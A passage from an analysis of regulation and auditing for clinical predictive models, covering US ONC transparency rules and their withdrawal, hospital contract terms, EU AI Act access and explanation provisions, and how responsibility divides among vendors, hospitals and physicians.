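Many predictive tools reach hospitals as part of their health records software, which a different agency certifies. This is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC. Its HTI-1 rule of January 2024 required certified software to display 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the software's developer supplied. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), divides them into nine groups:

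| Group | Attributes | Example | Could the developer mark them unavailable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who paid for development | No |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients | No |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks and limitations | No |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Whether the model uses race | No |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer reduced bias | No |
| External validation | 4 | Who did the testing | Yes, all |
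| Measured performance | 5 | Validity in data from another source | Yes, 3 of 5 |
| Monitoring | 4 | Validity in local data | Yes, 2 of 4 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model | Yes, both |

Developers could therefore mark 11 of the 31 as unavailable, including most of what a hospital would need to predict how a model will perform on its own patients. The first Epic sepsis model did worse in outside studies than in the vendor's, but a label could have met every requirement with figures from the developer's own data alone.

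The rule also did not require a full list of inputs. Developers had to disclose whether a model used any of nine kinds of personal information, such as race, sex, date of birth or social circumstances. Antibiotic orders, the input that weakened the first Epic model, are not among the nine. Developers also had to describe the model's output, but they might have met this requirement by writing "risk of sepsis", without mentioning the billing codes that defined sepsis in the training data.

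Even a complete model card is not an explanation method, because it describes the model as a whole and is the same for a patient who scores 40 as for one who scores 4. The developer writes the card, and a hospital cannot check most of it without stored scores or access to the model. But a card can contain facts that no attribution method could recover, such as who the training patients were and what the developer trained the model to predict. The audits of the Epic model and the cost-based risk score depended on such facts.

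Of HTI-1's provisions, the risk management rules came closest to requiring explanations. Developers had to analyse each tool's risks under eight headings, including "intelligibility", and take steps to reduce them. The rules did not specify how to measure intelligibility.

### Why the attributes are going

ONC has withdrawn both requirements. Its HTI-5 rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). One of the revised criteria contained the source attributes and the risk management duties. The Federal Register published the rule on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on December 28, except for three instructions that take effect on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The old requirements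 apply until the rule takes effect.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at any attribute. In 2024 it had estimated that transparency could save up to 3 billion dollars over ten years by leading hospitals to choose better sepsis models, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. Developers had also complained that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without meeting the same requirements.

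The lack of public evidence is a weak argument for ONC's view, because the attributes had been available for less than a year, only a limited set of users in each hospital could open them, and hospitals do not usually publish what their purchasing committees read. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic sepsis model seven months after the attributes became available, which does support ONC's view. Either their staff had not read the label or they had not changed their minds after reading it, though the label may have omitted the outside results.

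Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some argued that it was meant mainly for the hospital teams that buy, govern and monitor software, not for bedside clinicians. That is a good answer to the complaint that clinicians ignored it, since a committee may need to read a model card only once to reject a product.

Hospitals still have duties that depend on the missing information. The federal nondiscrimination rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the source attributes as a way to help clinicians comply with this rule. Since querying a model cannot prove that it never uses the race field, a hospital without the label must rely on the vendor's word or have someone inspect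 the model.

The HTI-5 rule (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026) may eventually make querying easier. In it, ONC plans to focus future certification on standard interfaces that do more than read data. If records systems also let outside software write data, an auditor could enter invented patients without a workaround for each vendor. But this is only a plan, and write access alone would not oblige a vendor to return a score.

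### What to put in the contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. That would restore the label but not its gaps, and it would still provide no access to the model. A better contract would also cover the following:

| Contract term | What it allows | Was it among the 31 attributes? |
|---|---|---|
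| Full list of inputs and the exact definition of the predicted outcome | Spotting inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion, or a poor choice of outcome | Only in part |
| Test results from outside hospitals | Judging how well the model transfers | Yes, but the developer could mark them unavailable |
| An agreed number of audit queries | Changing one input at a time, or running KernelSHAP | No |
| Inspection of the model by an independent auditor | Confirming that the model does not read a given field | No |
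| Notice of updates, with the old version kept running for a time | Comparing explanations before and after | Only in part |
| The right to publish results | Warning other hospitals | No |

A large hospital group may be able to negotiate all of this, but a small hospital probably can't. Small hospitals also gained the most from a requirement that applied to every certified product. Hospitals could recover some bargaining power by agreeing on standard terms and refusing to buy without them.

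The hospital also has to monitor the model itself. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that federal certification will no longer check whether developers watch for declines in a model's performance. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes.

A Medicare pilot called WISeR illustrates the value of such records. Six companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and learned that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the companies in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, raising the total to 84%. These approvals don't prove that the AI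 was wrong, since the pilot requires a clinician to review any request that the software does not approve. But they show how much the human review matters, and finding this out required no explanation method or access to the models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include medical devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs this approval, so a sepsis model sold in the EU would normally count as high-risk.

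Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A developer could argue that this last item does not apply to a system without an explanation feature. The general duty to make outputs interpretable would still apply, but the Act does not define how interpretable they must be.

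Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too readily, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what could help. In the randomised trial with biased models, heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from faulty predictions, which is a reason not to rely on such tools alone.

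Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rest on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Few patients will benefit, because the list includes emergency triage and eligibility for public health services but not medical devices in general. A patient whom a triage system ranked low could ask the hospital what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but a patient for whom a sepsis system failed to raise an alert could not. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", and a list of Shapley values is unlikely to be so for most patients.

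The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays these obligations. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027, and to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. As of December 2026, neither article binds the makers of medical devices. Products already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The 2028 date may matter less if the medical device laws are revised as the Commission proposed in December 2025, because these requirements would then no longer apply directly to devices.

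Data protection law already gives patients a narrower right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation needs only query access. The right applies to automated decisions, so it might cover a score that staff follow without question, but it does not usually cover one that a doctor weighs along with other evidence.

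### Who may look inside under EU law

Article 74 gives national regulators full access to a developer's documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, where they need it for their work. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to check compliance and tests based on the documentation and data have not settled the question.

The source code for a neural network may specify its layers and training procedure without containing the weights, which an auditor needs to compute a gradient or run Grad-CAM. Annex VII of the Act lets a notified body examine the trained model and its parameters, again only as a last resort and on a reasoned request, and this power extends to medical devices. The organisation that certifies a sepsis model could therefore run TreeSHAP on it, but the hospital that uses the model could not.

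The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Explanation of individual outputs | Kind of method named | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Effectively, as a condition for exemption | None | None |
| HTI-1 source attributes, until December 28 | No | None | None |
| US nondiscrimination rule | No | None | None |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users must be able to interpret outputs | None | None |
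| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, but not for medical devices in general | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 74 and Annex VII | No | None | Source code for regulators and the trained model for notified bodies, both as a last resort |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for automated decisions | None | None |

Leaving the method open is sensible, because a law that required SHAP would also have to specify the reference data and how to fill in unknown features, and the best choice depends on the question. But it also lets a vendor choose whichever method makes its product look best.

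### The case for internal access

Under the EU rules, internal access is a last resort, but Casper and colleagues argue that it should be a normal part of a rigorous audit. They argue that queries cannot rule out failures, and they make several other arguments about what an auditor with only query access will miss.

Access to a model's gradients makes the search for failures far more efficient. An auditor who can only query the model has to try many changes to an image to find a small one that makes the model classify a malignant skin lesion as benign. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which pixels to alter. Internal access also lets auditors alter the model's activations directly, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a fault that seemed to have disappeared comes back.

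Casper and colleagues also point out that query access makes it hard to study a system's parts separately. A hospital's sepsis alert may combine a model, a local recalibration and a rule that silences repeated alerts. If the alert fails to sound for one group of patients, queries to the whole system may not show which part is at fault. An auditor who finds a fault through queries may also be unable to tell the developer much about how to fix it.

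These arguments are strongest for scans and clinical notes, which can vary in more ways than anyone could test. The racial associations that Ahsan and Wallace found inside a language model are an example. The arguments are weaker for a score with 40 inputs, where an auditor can change every input in turn for thousands of patients.

Internal access alone is not enough either, as the audit of the cost-based risk score showed. Casper and colleagues ask for documentation, data and the developer's test results as well as access to the model.

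### Trade secrets, security and cost

Vendors object that internal access would expose trade secrets. How much it would add to the exposure depends on the model. The log odds of a logistic regression with 40 inputs are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_{40}x_{40}$$

Each query with an exact probability gives one equation, so 41 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate all 41 coefficients. Even a modest query-based audit of such a model therefore reveals most of it, unless the vendor rounds the scores or conceals how it prepares the inputs. Copying a large neural network through queries would take far more effort and give an imperfect result, while anyone with the weights has the whole product.

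Each additional copy of a model's weights also increases security risks. Someone who steals the weights can search for weaknesses in private, and weights can sometimes reveal information about patients in the training data. Cost is a more practical objection, since a right of access would be worth little to a hospital that could not afford to use it. Few hospitals employ anyone who could carry out an internal audit, and the skin-cancer audit took months of computing.

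These are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards that could work together. The technical safeguard is the remote access to the developer's servers described earlier. It still needs care, because a single gradient of a logistic regression's log odds gives the full list of coefficients. The physical safeguard is to have auditors work at the developer's premises, on a computer that the developer supervises. Contracts can also forbid auditors to disclose what they learn or to work for a competitor.

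The auditor then needs to know that the model on the vendor's computer is the one the hospital uses. The hospital can help by supplying the inputs and stored scores of, say, 500 past patients for comparison.

A reasonable compromise is to make access depend on the question and on the risk to patients. Every hospital could get access to stored scores and a fixed number of queries, while a shared auditor or a regulator inspects the internals of models that many hospitals use. If 731 hospitals used the same model and shared the cost of one inspection, each would pay very little. The EU's last-resort rule is weak here because an auditor must first show that other tests were insufficient, which the auditor can't do when those tests miss the fault.

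### Vendor, hospital and physician

The physician makes the decision about the patient but sees less of the model than the vendor, which can see everything, or the hospital, which chooses and installs it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations.

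The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that liability should fall on those best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and that an organisation that forces doctors to use a system should be held liable if the doctors cannot reduce the risk themselves. In June 2025 the AMA also called for clinical AI tools to explain their outputs in terms that physicians can interpret and act on. It wanted an independent body, not the developer, to judge whether a tool is explainable, and warned against treating explanations as a substitute for evidence that a tool is safe and effective. The warning fits experimental evidence that people can rate an explanation highly without noticing that the model is faulty.

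In practice, each party can answer for what it can check:

- The vendor can answer for the inputs, the definition of the outcome, the faithfulness of any explanation that it displays and the results of outside tests.
- The hospital can answer for the way it connects the model to its records, the alert threshold, local accuracy and differences between groups of patients.
- The physician can answer for comparing the output with the patient, and for reporting outputs that make no sense.

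The AI Act divides some duties in a similar way. A hospital that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs could supply the stored scores that an auditor needs.

New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A patient could therefore obtain evidence about a model's internals that the hospital had no legal right to see when it bought the product.
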